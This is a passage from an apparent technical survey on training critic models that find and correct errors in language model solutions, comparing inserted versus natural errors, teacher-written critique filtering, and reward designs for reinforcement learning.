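Tang and colleagues compared three kinds of training data for the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using the same problems and solutions. In the first, the model inserted a bug into a correct solution, then critiqued and corrected the buggy version. In the second, it critiqued natural solutions directly. In the third, it critiqued natural solutions with access to a reference solution, which the trained critic never saw. Correction accuracy is how often following a critique yields a correct final answer, and here it is averaged over three sets of test solutions.

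| Critic's training data | Correction accuracy | F1 for finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| Bugs inserted by the model | 49.0% | unstable |
| Natural solutions, no reference | 55.1% | 38.7% |
| Natural solutions, with a reference | 58.3% | 45.1% |

The critics trained on inserted bugs got worse at correction as the training data grew, and ended up worse than the model with no critique training. Tang and colleagues read the bugs and found them simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic errors and mixed-up variables. One bug got a basic property of absolute values wrong, and another used the wrong price range. A critic trained on thousands of these may learn to look for arithmetic errors even when the real error is in the approach.

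The gap between 49.0% and 58.3% overstates the effect of the source of the errors, because only the better critic's training data drew on reference solutions. A fairer comparison uses the critic trained on natural solutions critiqued without a reference. By that comparison, the source of the errors accounts for about 6 points of the gap and the reference for about 3.

The result also doesn't refute CriticGPT's method, although Tang and colleagues cite it as the basis for their bug-insertion procedure. People wrote CriticGPT's bugs and tried to get them past an existing critic. Tang and colleagues had a model write the bugs, and their two-step procedure did not favour bugs that a critic would miss. The experiment shows that a model's easy bugs make poor training data for maths critics. Nobody has repeated the comparison with a fourth group trained on human-written bugs.

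### When the inserted errors match the real ones

The simplicity of inserted errors is not the whole problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) studied a model's real errors and inserted ones just like them, but this mostly failed. They wanted to train a solver to notice and fix its own mistakes as it worked, not to train a separate critic, and to do so without the compute that reinforcement learning requires. The idea came from self-driving cars, where developers shift the camera's position during training so that the car learns to steer back into its lane.

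They used two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which every move fills a cell that has only one possible number. The three models, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each model and task, the team trained one version on correct solutions only. For the other version, they put between one and four errors into 20% of the solutions, at random places. Each error replaced one correct step with three:

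1. A wrong step, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252.
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake".
3. The original correct step, 9872 + 86380 = 96252.

They also masked the loss on the wrong step, so the model could read the error but didn't train to produce it.

To make the errors realistic, they first looked at the mistakes trained models made. For multiplication, they settled on six types, including forgotten carries and single wrong digits. They also tried asking language models for realistic errors, but the output often flagged the mistake or contained an implausible one. They then measured how well the multiplication errors matched those the models made. For each of the three models, they took 100 faulty solutions, cut each one off just before its first error, and generated 10,000 candidate errors for that step. The candidates included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0%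 for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. Many of the matches weren't flukes, since for 70% of Qwen2.5's errors the generator gave the exact wrong step a probability above 15%.

Even so, the extra training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama but nothing for Gemma. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the models solutions that stopped just after an error and checked whether the next words were "Ah! I made a mistake". The natural errors came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

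| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error often wasn't enough to fix it. Qwen2.5 went on to correct 99% of inserted multiplication errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the same wrong step. Adding randomness to the model's choice of words, or giving the correction more weight in training, made little difference.

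The coverage figures are for multiplication only, so they can't explain the fall from 94% to 8% on Sudoku. But Gemma's fall from 83% to 20% was on multiplication, where the inserted errors covered 99% of the errors Gemma made on its own.

Even when the training data includes the errors a model makes, the model may not learn to detect them in the steps where it makes them. Most inserted errors fall on steps that the model would have got right, so it can learn to object whenever the written step differs from the one it would have written. This shortcut fails when the error is the model's own. If the model would compute 9872 + 86380 as 106252, the written step matches its prediction and it doesn't object. If something else prompts it to try again, it writes 106252 again. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the repeated errors, and they also suspect that the original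 step is still the most likely one under the model.

A separate critic has some advantages over Wu and colleagues' models. It usually reads another model's work, and a step to which one model assigns high probability may be improbable under another. Wu and colleagues' models also had to flag an error in the very next words and then continue the solution, while a separate critic can redo the calculation before giving a verdict and doesn't have to continue the solution. These advantages shrink if the critic and solver come from the same base model, since both probably assign high probability to many of the same wrong steps. Wu and colleagues' models were also tiny by current standards. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust a critic's score on inserted errors, but it doesn't predict how far that score will fall on natural ones.

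### Errors present from the start of training

Ye and colleagues got a much better result by training models on inserted errors from the beginning. Their problems ask for a quantity that depends on several others, and the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. They inserted this mistake, followed by a marker for the model to go back. On the hardest problems in one test, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when they gave each step a 50% chance of an inserted error. Masking the errors was unnecessary. Models trained with a 20% chance per step went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they hadn't picked up a habit of making mistakes.

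Simpler errors worked nearly as well as true ones when they were infrequent. To make them, the team inserted a randomly chosen later step from the same solution, without checking which quantities could not yet be computed. Average accuracy across all the tests was 91.8% with error-free data, 97.5% with the best mix of true errors, and 95.5% with a 10% chance of the simpler errors. Raising that chance to 50% lowered accuracy to 74.6%.

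Adding the errors later was far less effective. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models that had been trained on error-free solutions, using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. This gave no significant improvement, and the versions with the fewest added parameters made the models worse. Retraining the whole model worked, but it took as much data as the original training.

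The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Ye and colleagues designed their problems to exclude arithmetic and common sense, so their models could make essentially one kind of error, and the inserted errors were of that kind. Their models also had no settled habits when the errors were introduced, whereas Wu and colleagues' models had already finished their general training. Either difference could explain Ye and colleagues' better result, and neither experiment separates the two.

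Ye and colleagues also found a gap similar to the one Wu and colleagues measured. A small detector applied to a model's internal state was 99% accurate at identifying whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, but it detected only about 60% of the mistakes the model had just made itself.

Most critics, like Wu and colleagues' solvers, start from a finished model, so a developer can't count on the gains from early training. But Ye and colleagues found it much easier to teach a finished model to detect errors than to correct them, and detection is the larger part of a critic's job.

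### Choosing a source

Developers know where inserted errors are, but these errors may be less useful for training critics than the ones models make on their own. When a program can check the work, as with code that has tests, inserted errors are easy to produce, and the main concern is that they are too easy to find. Keeping only those that a current critic misses should help, as it did for CriticGPT. For maths problems with known answers, natural errors seem the better default, provided there is a reliable way to locate and explain them. When there are no tests or known answers, basing inserted errors on a few labelled failures is a reasonable approach, but the evidence for it so far is mostly that people find the results realistic.

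Whatever the source of the training errors, the developer should test the critic on natural errors kept out of training, preferably from a solver that contributed no training data. The test set should also include correct answers, with separate scores for errors caught and correct work accepted, because the average of the two can rise while the critic misses more errors, as it did on DeltaBench. Repeating the test as the training set grows is also worthwhile, since the SCRIT critics trained on inserted bugs got worse with more data.

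Such a test set can take a lot of expert time to label. According to Yu and colleagues, labelling the fewer than 200 failures in Who&When took over 30 hours, and the labellers still disagreed more than half the time. But a test needs far fewer examples than training does, and for maths, collections like ProcessBench already exist. Testing on more inserted errors would be easier, but it would have given the false impression that Wu and colleagues' Sudoku solver recognised 94% of its own mistakes.

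## Having models write the critiques and filtering the results

Once a developer has a supply of flawed answers, somebody still has to write the critiques. People do this well but slowly. For *Shepherd*, an outside firm quoted $8 for each critique, and the finished set had only 1,317 of them. Most developers therefore have a teacher write the critiques and train a smaller model to imitate it. The recipe has four steps:

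1. Choose questions and collect answers to them, often from several models so that the faults vary.
2. Prompt the teacher to critique each answer.
3. Discard the critiques that fail some check.
4. Fine-tune the smaller model on the rest, with the question and answer as input and the critique as the target.

The fine-tuning itself has changed little. *CriticGen* (2026) still uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on targets containing a score, a reason, a suggested revision and a refined answer. Its developers wanted to test their data, so they left out a further stage of preference training, where any gains might come from noise in the reward model or the choice of pairs. Much of the effort since 2023 has gone into prompting the teacher and filtering out its bad critiques.

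### Open critics from 2023

*Shepherd* didn't use a teacher model. Besides paying annotators to write critiques, its developers at Meta collected replies to answers on Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit communities. They kept a reply if it contained a phrase like "incorrect" or "beg to differ", or if the answer's author edited the answer afterward. A reply that called an answer wrong also needed more votes than the answer, though votes are a rough test of quality. The paid annotators saw a correct output next to the one they were criticising, an advantage that later methods gave to models.

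*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to write critiques, and did so on a much larger scale. The team took 63,967 instructions, sampled four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 comment on all 255,864 answers in the role of a tutor. They trained UltraCM, a critic with 13 billion parameters, on these comments. They relied mainly on careful prompting and varied answers to keep the quality up.

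For Auto-J, presented in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), Li, Sun and colleagues wrote 332 criteria for 58 kinds of task and gave GPT-4 the relevant ones when it compared two answers. They discarded GPT-4's judgment if its preference disagreed with an existing human label. When GPT-4 critiqued single answers, the criteria made its critiques too narrow, so they collected one critique with the criteria and one without, and had GPT-4 merge them.

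In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a critic that scores answers against a rubric the user supplies. GPT-4 expanded 50 hand-written rubrics into 1,000, then wrote 100,000 answers, each intended to earn a particular score from 1 to 5, and matching feedback. Setting the scores in advance kept them balanced, but the faults in the answers reflected GPT-4's idea of what a 2 or a 3 looks like. The critic is also designed to take a reference answer that would score a 5, which many users won't have.

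Larger datasets and training on a model's own evaluations have since overtaken all four. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FARE, a pair of open evaluators from Salesforce. The researchers assembled 2.5 million examples covering five tasks, such as comparing two answers and finding the wrong step in a solution. Each example had a known correct verdict but usually no critique. The model being trained wrote four evaluations of each example, and the researchers kept one at random from those that reached the correct verdict, or dropped the example if none did. They then trained the model on the kept evaluations and used the updated model for the next batch.

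No teacher writes anything during this main stage, so the model doesn't have to imitate text unlike its own. The smaller of the two models, however, was first trained on a larger model's outputs. The larger one, FARE-20B, scored 84.4 on ProcessBench, the collection of maths solutions with hand-labelled errors, compared with 73.9 for the model it started from and 84.6 for GPT-5. On JudgeBench, a test of choosing between two answers, it scored 64.3, which was better than open judges with 70 billion parameters but far behind GPT-5's 84.9.

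Xu and colleagues' filter checks only the verdict, which is a weak test when there are only two options. A model guessing at random would be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), and the critique attached to the correct guess would go into the training data. The filter is stronger when the model has to find the wrong step in a long solution, because a random guess is much less likely to be right.

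Some direct evidence shows that judges can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated judges' reasons as well as their verdicts, and found that training that rewarded only the verdict made the reasons worse. Rewarding a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right raised its score for sound reasoning from 25% to 37%, which is still low.

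### Rubber-stamping

Teacher models often approve wrong steps. Tang and colleagues call this "rubber-stamping" and found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did it frequently when asked to critique maths solutions with no other help.

This isn't very surprising, because finding an error can be as hard as solving the problem. A critic has to do the multiplication to notice that 4 × 12 is not 46, and it may have to work out a correct proof to notice where another proof goes wrong. A critic that can't do this has to judge a solution by how it reads, and wrong solutions written by language models generally read as smoothly as right ones.

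SCRIT, Tang and colleagues' method, gives the writer a reference solution. The writer then works through four stages:

1. It analyses the reference solution, noting the main concepts, the crucial steps and likely pitfalls.
2. It checks the other solution step by step and stops at the first error.
3. It states whether the solution is correct and, if not, which step fails first.
4. It writes a correction that keeps the steps before the error and completes the solution properly.

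With a reference solution, the model writing the critique can compare two solutions instead of solving the problem itself. If one gives 48 and the other 46, it only has to work out which is right. Tang and colleagues argue that this works even when the solutions use different methods, because correct solutions to a problem tend to share the same underlying ideas. A simpler explanation is that the reference reveals the final answer, and therefore that there is an error to look for. Their comparison didn't include a model that saw only the final answer, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

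Either way, the reference helps. A critic trained on 10,000 reference-guided critiques reached a correction accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 55.1% for one trained on 170,000 unguided critiques.

Giving the model the reference answer also lets it reach the right verdict without finding the mistake. If the reference answer is 33, for example, the model may approve every step before the last and then mark the last one wrong because it doesn't give 33. Training on such a critique teaches the critic nothing about finding errors.

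### Checking the correction

To remove such critiques, SCRIT has the same model read the correction without the reference and judge whether it is a fully correct solution. SCRIT discards the critique if the model finds any error. Of the 665,000 solutions, 342,000 (51.4%) had a critique that passed. Tang and colleagues then balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, which left 170,000 training examples.

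The checker works without a reference, and critics without one tend to accept wrong answers. Tang and colleagues' test also doesn't compare the correction's final answer with the answer key, although that would be easy to add. But the check has another benefit, because the finished critic will have to work without a reference, and a correction that the model can verify that way is more likely to be one it could learn to produce that way. Training the critic on corrections it couldn't learn to produce without a reference would be like training a model on code review comments that depend on files it can't see.

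Tang and colleagues measured what several of these choices were worth by training critics on 10,000 examples at a time and changing one thing in each run:

| Training data | Correction accuracy | F1 for finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe (validated, half of the solutions right) | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| No validation | 56.0% | 37.2% |
| 75% of the solutions right | 55.1% | 38.1% |
| 25% of the solutions right | 56.6% | 41.0% |
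| Only school and competition problems from two collections | 55.4% | 38.8% |
| Harder problems preferred | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Easier problems preferred | 56.2% | 42.3% |

Dropping validation lowered correction accuracy by 0.8 points and F1 by 3.0 points. The larger drop in F1 makes sense because a critic that learns to approve every step except the last can still write its own correct solution, but it will misidentify the step that contains the error.

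Too many correct solutions also hurt performance, probably because they reward a critic for approving things. Tang and colleagues conclude that a higher proportion of wrong solutions is better, and 75% wrong did beat 25%. Compared with an even split, however, 75% wrong raised F1 by 0.8 and lowered correction accuracy by 0.2, differences that could easily be noise. An even split looks like a sensible default, though the evidence is clearer for avoiding a set dominated by correct solutions.

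The full training run helped most when all the solutions were wrong, raising correction accuracy from 39.7% to 50.0%. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.1% on an even mix of right and wrong solutions, and only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the base model's own solutions. That last gain may be small partly because many of the model's own solutions were already right, which left less room to improve. The small gain also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models are bad at noticing their own mistakes.

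SCRIT can be repeated, with the trained critic writing and checking the new critiques. Tang and colleagues did this for three rounds, and both measures improved each time. Every round also used reference solutions that other models had helped to supply, so the model was not learning only from itself. Three rounds can't rule out slower problems, such as the narrowing of ratings that *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found in models trained on synthetic reviews.

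The method depends on correct references. About 15% of the answers in SCRIT's key are probably wrong, and a model given a wrong reference may report an error in a correct solution. Xu and colleagues did not let their evaluators write their own reference answers, partly because a wrong one can severely damage the evaluation.

### Hints and repeated revisions

If the developer knows more about the error, the writer can have more help. AutoMathCritique, a method from Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, creates flawed solutions in three ways and gives the teacher, GPT-4o, different hints for each:

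| How the solver (Llama 3 8B) produces the flawed solution | What GPT-4o sees besides the solution |
|---|---|
| It attempts the problem until it fails | A correct solution |
| It redoes the later steps of a correct solution with more randomness | A correct solution and the step where the error probably starts |
| It inserts a common type of error into a correct solution and continues from there | The exact place and nature of the error |

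Xi and colleagues mix natural errors with inserted ones and give GPT-4o, the teacher model, the most help with the inserted ones. For correct solutions, they give it no hints and keep its critique only if it marks every step as correct. This filter removes critiques that report errors in correct solutions, but a teacher that approved everything would always pass, so only the flawed solutions test whether the teacher can find errors.

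Xi and colleagues filter critiques of flawed solutions by having the solver revise its solution ten times using each critique. They keep a critique if more than 30% of the revisions reach the right answer. They call this soft filtering, as opposed to hard filtering, which requires only one success.

Suppose a critique is useless, but the solver ignores it and fixes the solution by itself 15% of the time. Hard filtering, which requires only one of ten revisions to succeed, would keep 80% of such critiques. Requiring at least four successes would keep only 5%.

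The result was 76,321 critiques for about 15,000 problems. Crowdworkers checked random samples and judged 1.2% of the records to be low quality. In a separate check of GPT-4o critiques collected for critique fine-tuning, about 20% contained errors. The filter probably explains part of this gap, but the problems in the filtered dataset were also easier, and the crowdworkers may have missed subtle mistakes.

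Critics trained on this data provided much of the benefit of the teacher's critiques. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the solver got 54.8% right alone, 79.5% after revising with GPT-4o's critiques, and 76.9% with those of a 70-billion-parameter critic. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the same data raised the score to only 63.3%, so the critic's size evidently matters a lot. On MATH, a harder set, the large critic provided about three quarters of GPT-4o's improvement.

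### Pooling several teachers

References and revisions need a known answer, which essays and advice don't have. One alternative is to ask several teachers and combine what they find. MultiCritique, which Lan, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (2024), works roughly as follows:

1. Four models critique the same answer.
2. The pipeline splits their critiques into separate points.
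3. GPT-4 grades each point.
4. GPT-4 merges the sound points into a single critique.

Several models may find faults that a single teacher would miss, and grading each point separately keeps one hallucinated problem from spoiling an otherwise good critique. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the data clearly beat other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and came close to GPT-4 and models with 70 billion.

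The grading is the weak point, because any correct objection that GPT-4 rejects is lost, even if all four models raised it. Pooling also can't fix mistakes that all the models share, which are likely when they were trained on similar text or on each other's output.

*MentalHospital* (2026), which evaluates simulated psychiatric consultations, uses votes instead of a grader. Five strong models each write an evaluation and give a score from 1 to 5. If enough of them agree on a score, the evaluations with that score become training targets. The team saves disputed cases for a later stage of training. Agreement on a score is only weak evidence that the evaluations are sound, because five models can give a 4 for five different reasons and all five evaluations still go into the data.

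### One record and four critiques

The pencil problem shows what each of these filters can catch. The solver writes 4 × 12 = 46, then 46 − 15 = 31. The answer key has 33, so the solution goes to a teacher, along with a reference solution that has 48 in the first step. Here are four critiques the teacher might write, with the likely outcome of each check:

| Critique | Compare the verdict with the key | Validate the correction | Revise ten times | Grade each claim |
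|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Both steps are right, so the answer is 31." | Rejected | Rejected, if the checker does the multiplication | Usually rejected | Rejected |
| B. "Both steps are right, but the final answer should be 33." | Kept | Rejected, if the checker notices that the steps don't lead to 33 | Probably kept | Rejected |
| C. "Step 1 is wrong: 4 × 12 is 44. The answer is 29." | Kept | Rejected, if the checker does the multiplication | Usually rejected | Rejected |
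| D. "Step 1 is wrong because it adds 4 and 12. Multiplying gives 48, so the answer is 33." | Kept | Kept | Kept | Rejected, if the grader notices that 4 + 12 is 16 |

Critique A approves the solution without checking it, and almost any filter would remove it. Critique B was written by a model that saw the reference answer. Testing it on ten revisions may not expose the problem, because the critique gives the solver the answer to copy.

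Critique C gives the right verdict and picks the right step, but its writer hasn't understood the mistake. Tang and colleagues found real examples of this when they tested critics. In a problem about handshakes, one critic picked the same faulty step as a human annotator, but its correction gave 22 handshakes when the answer was 12. Any method that follows the correction through to an answer has a good chance of catching such critiques.

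Critique D is difficult to filter out. Its verdict, the step it identifies and its correction are all right, but its explanation is false. The solver did multiply, but got the wrong product. A check that looks only at those results will keep the critique.

How much D matters depends on who reads it. A solver can still revise its work correctly, because D gives the product as 48. But D will mislead a person trying to find out what went wrong, and a critic trained on thousands of such critiques will learn to make up plausible causes for the errors it finds.

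Several groups have recently added checks on the explanation itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful as guidance. The paper notes that filtering on the outcome alone lets through critiques that are vague or unrelated to the improvement. The added check would probably reject B but not D, which is both relevant and useful. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the weakness be real, that the solver act on the feedback, and that the targeted part of the answer improve. Whether D passes depends on whether the check for a real weakness also covers its cause.

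*Judging the Justification* (2026) addresses the problem most directly. It takes several judgments with the same correct verdict, assesses whether the reasons in each are valid and support the verdict, and trains the judge to prefer the better-reasoned ones. It needs no reference explanation. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from human-written critiques and uses a second critic to apply those criteria to data that has only verdicts.

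These methods should catch some critiques like D, and both reportedly produce better judges. But a model still has to decide whether an explanation is true, which takes one addition for the pencil problem but may be as hard as writing the critique for an olympiad problem.

### Filtering favours easy problems

SCRIT's filter kept 91.8% of the critiques for GSM8K and 77.6% for Orca-Math, both sets of fairly simple problems, but 27.1% for olympiad problems. When the seven solvers had given seven different answers, a sign of a hard problem, it kept 15.5%. The rate varied much less with the model that wrote the solution, from 48.9% to 57.4%.

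If a developer started with 1,000 GSM8K solutions and 1,000 olympiad solutions, filtering at these rates would leave 918 GSM8K solutions and 271 olympiad solutions. Olympiad problems would fall from half of the data to 23%. Filtering would mostly remove the examples a critic needs most, where a reader can't easily find the error alone.

Some of this filtering is correct, since teachers do write worse critiques of harder problems. But the checks also reject good critiques when a problem is hard. Suppose a problem is so hard that, even with an excellent critique, only 30% of the solver's revisions succeed. Xi and colleagues require more than three successes in ten, so they would discard that critique about 65% of the time. An equally good critique of an easy problem, with an 80% success rate, would almost always pass. Xu and colleagues' method is also biased against hard problems, because it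 drops any example on which the model gets all four verdicts wrong.

The damage may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Tang and colleagues found that preferring easier problems raised F1 by 2.1 points and lowered correction accuracy by only 0.6, while preferring harder ones lowered both. They suspect the critiques of easier problems were more precise. The finished critic also improved on hard problems it hadn't trained on. Its F1 rose from 25.5% to 32.5% on the olympiad part of ProcessBench and from 20.0% to 27.8% on the hardest part, compared with a rise from 68.9% to 80.2% on GSM8K. Clean critiques of easy problems seem to be more useful than unreliable critiques of hard ones, at least at this scale.

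The critic still misses most errors in olympiad solutions. Xu and colleagues make better use of the hard examples that pass the filter by training on them last in each batch, which helped a lot with finding wrong steps but hardly at all with comparing answers. Developers could also sample more critiques for each hard problem until one passes. But each extra attempt gives a bad critique another chance to pass by luck, so the threshold would have to rise with the number of attempts.

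## Training critics by the results of their critiques

Filters like SCRIT's use a critique's results only to decide whether a model should learn to imitate it. A critic can also learn from those results directly, by writing its own critiques and receiving a reward for each one. CriticGPT was trained in roughly this way, but its rewards came from a model that predicted how people would rank critiques. More recent methods reward a critic for what happens when a solver acts on its critique, or for making claims that turn out to be true.

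Training a critic to copy another model's critiques can teach it to reach the right verdict without making its own critiques useful. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, keeping only those with the right verdict. On solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a hard American maths competition, the share of right verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the solver used these critiques to revise its solutions, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques typically located the error, but often gave only vague advice or restated the problem.

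Copying doesn't always fail this badly. *CriticGen* learns entirely by copying, and its revisions improved 73.17% of answers. However, GPT-5 judged these improvements, and it had also written the critiques and revisions that CriticGen copied.

### Three things to reward

| Reward | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 if the critic's verdict on the answer is right, otherwise 0 | The true verdict |
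| Revision | Number of correct revised answers ÷ number of revised answers | A solver to revise, and an answer key or tests |
| Real faults | A rating from 0 to 1 of whether the stated faults exist | A person or model that can check them |

Several of the projects below train on these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and the algorithm compares each critique's reward *R*<sub>i</sub> with the rest of the group:

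*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes critiques with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If four critiques of the pencil solution earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so *A* is +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. If all four earn the same reward, the critic learns nothing from that answer.

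### Rewarding revisions that a judge prefers

Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), which Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, uses a revision reward that needs no answer key. A solver revises its answer *y*₀ several times using a critique *c*, and a judge model compares each revision *y*<sub>j</sub> with the original. The reward, called critique utility, is the average result:

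CU(*c*) = (1/*M*) × Σ PS(*y*<sub>j</sub>, *y*₀)

Here *M* is the number of revisions, and PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The team used four critiques per answer and five revisions per critique. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each revision against the original in both orders, for a total of 40 judgments per answer.

The training data came from 10,000 prompts covering dialogue, summarisation, question answering, maths and code. Four Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote and revised the answers. The team trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Auto-J and UltraCM.

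RCO collects all its critiques before training starts. It then adjusts the critic to make each critique's new probability fit this target:

log (new probability / old probability) = CU(*c*)/*β* − log *Z*

The constant *β* controls how much the critic may change, and *Z* is the average of e<sup>CU/*β*</sup> over the four critiques. For example, if *β* is 1 and the critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the first should become about 43% more likely and the last about 36% less likely.

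For comparison, the team trained the same critics on the judge's preferences between pairs of critiques, without using any revisions. The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B as the critic. GPT-4 judged critique utility in these tests. The last two columns show the share of correct final answers on two maths benchmarks.

| Critic | Critique utility | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 17.1% | 42.1% |
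| Llama 3 8B without critique training | 75.8 | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9 | 21.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with RCO | 84.3 | 32.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B without critique training | 82.2 | 36.9% | 76.1% |

RCO clearly improved the small critic. The judge rated it above a model almost nine times its size, but the larger model's critiques still led to more correct answers on both maths tests. A critic trained to score well with one judge may also score well with another for reasons unrelated to correctness.

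People who compared critiques of 200 answers slightly preferred RCO's to those of the critic trained on preferences (38% to 29.5%, with the rest ties). They preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%, which suggests that a critique that reads well isn't always one a solver can use.

RCO does not reward the verdict itself. If an answer is already excellent, a critique that approves it will usually lead to a tie and score about 0.5, while an objection that leads to a longer, more polished version could score 1. The reward therefore does little to train critics to approve good answers.

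### Rewarding programs that pass their tests

With code, unit tests can replace the judge. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method in which a critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic and the solver both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic was trained, on 18,820 programming problems.

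Training began with copying. The model wrote critiques with access to test results, including error messages for programs that failed some of the tests, and then learned to reproduce those critiques without seeing the results. The second stage used GRPO with the reward from the tests. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems:

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
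|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder without critique training | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After copying | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |

Copying taught the critic to fix more programs but also led it to break more, so the pass rate was no higher than with the untrained critic. After reinforcement learning, the pass rate reached 11.76%, the same as with an untrained critic that could see the test results. Five rounds of critique and revision raised it to 16.24%, even though the critic had trained only on single rounds.

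The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger solver, improve from 20.61% to 23.03% on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder (35.36%) than with those from the trained critic (33.39%).

Reinforcement learning improved the critic's verdicts much less. Their F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.19 to 68.55 with copying, where the critic saw the true verdicts, and then only to 69.10 with the revision reward.

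### Why revisions alone don't teach verdicts

*Critique-RL* examines this problem with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. Its developers tried three rewards based on the solver's answers before and after revision:

- The first pays 1 if the revised answer is right.
- The second subtracts the original answer's score from the revised answer's.
- The third pays 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 otherwise.

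The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. It stopped spoiling right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. These rewards differ only by the original answer's score, which no critique can change, so it makes sense that they had similar effects. The third reward made the critic too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but spoiled no fewer right ones. Each of the three rewards made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

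An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of a solver's answers are right. If the critic approves an answer, a right one stays right 95% of the time and a wrong one becomes right 5% of the time. If the critic objects, a right answer stays right 70% of the time and a wrong one becomes right 25% of the time. The table gives the average reward for three kinds of critic.

| Critic | Pays for a right revised answer | Pays mostly for fixes | Pays for a right verdict |
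|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Objects to everything | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Judges every answer correctly | 0.74 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

For a critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones, the first reward favors approving everything and the second favors objecting to everything. Perfect judgment scores highest in all three columns, but under the first reward it scores only 0.06 more than approving everything. The critic's verdict has little effect on that reward because the solver often keeps right answers despite a bad objection and often fails to fix wrong ones despite a good one. Under the verdict reward, the gap is 0.30, which gives a much clearer training signal.

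### Verdicts first, then revisions

*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first uses only the verdict reward, and the second maximises

*R*<sub>revision</sub> + 0.2 × *R*<sub>verdict</sub> − a penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic.

The verdict term and the penalty keep the critic from losing its judgment as it learns to give more useful advice. The critic first learned to copy 6,000 critiques, and then trained for 500 steps in each stage on problems from MATH, GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The critic and solver started from the same base model, with either 3 or 7 billion parameters. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with final accuracy followed by the share of right verdicts:

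| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% / – | 75.7% / – | 63.4% / – |
| Copying only | 51.8% / 67.6% | 78.8% / 79.4% | 59.5% / 68.7% |
| CTRL's reward | 53.9% / 71.4% | 81.4% / 83.4% | 65.0% / 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% / 85.2% | 87.7% / 90.4% | 65.8% / 78.1% |

On MATH, Critique-RL's verdicts were 13.8 points more accurate than those of the critic trained with CTRL's reward, but the solver's final accuracy was only 4.5 points higher. Detecting a wrong answer improves final accuracy only if the solver can then correct it.

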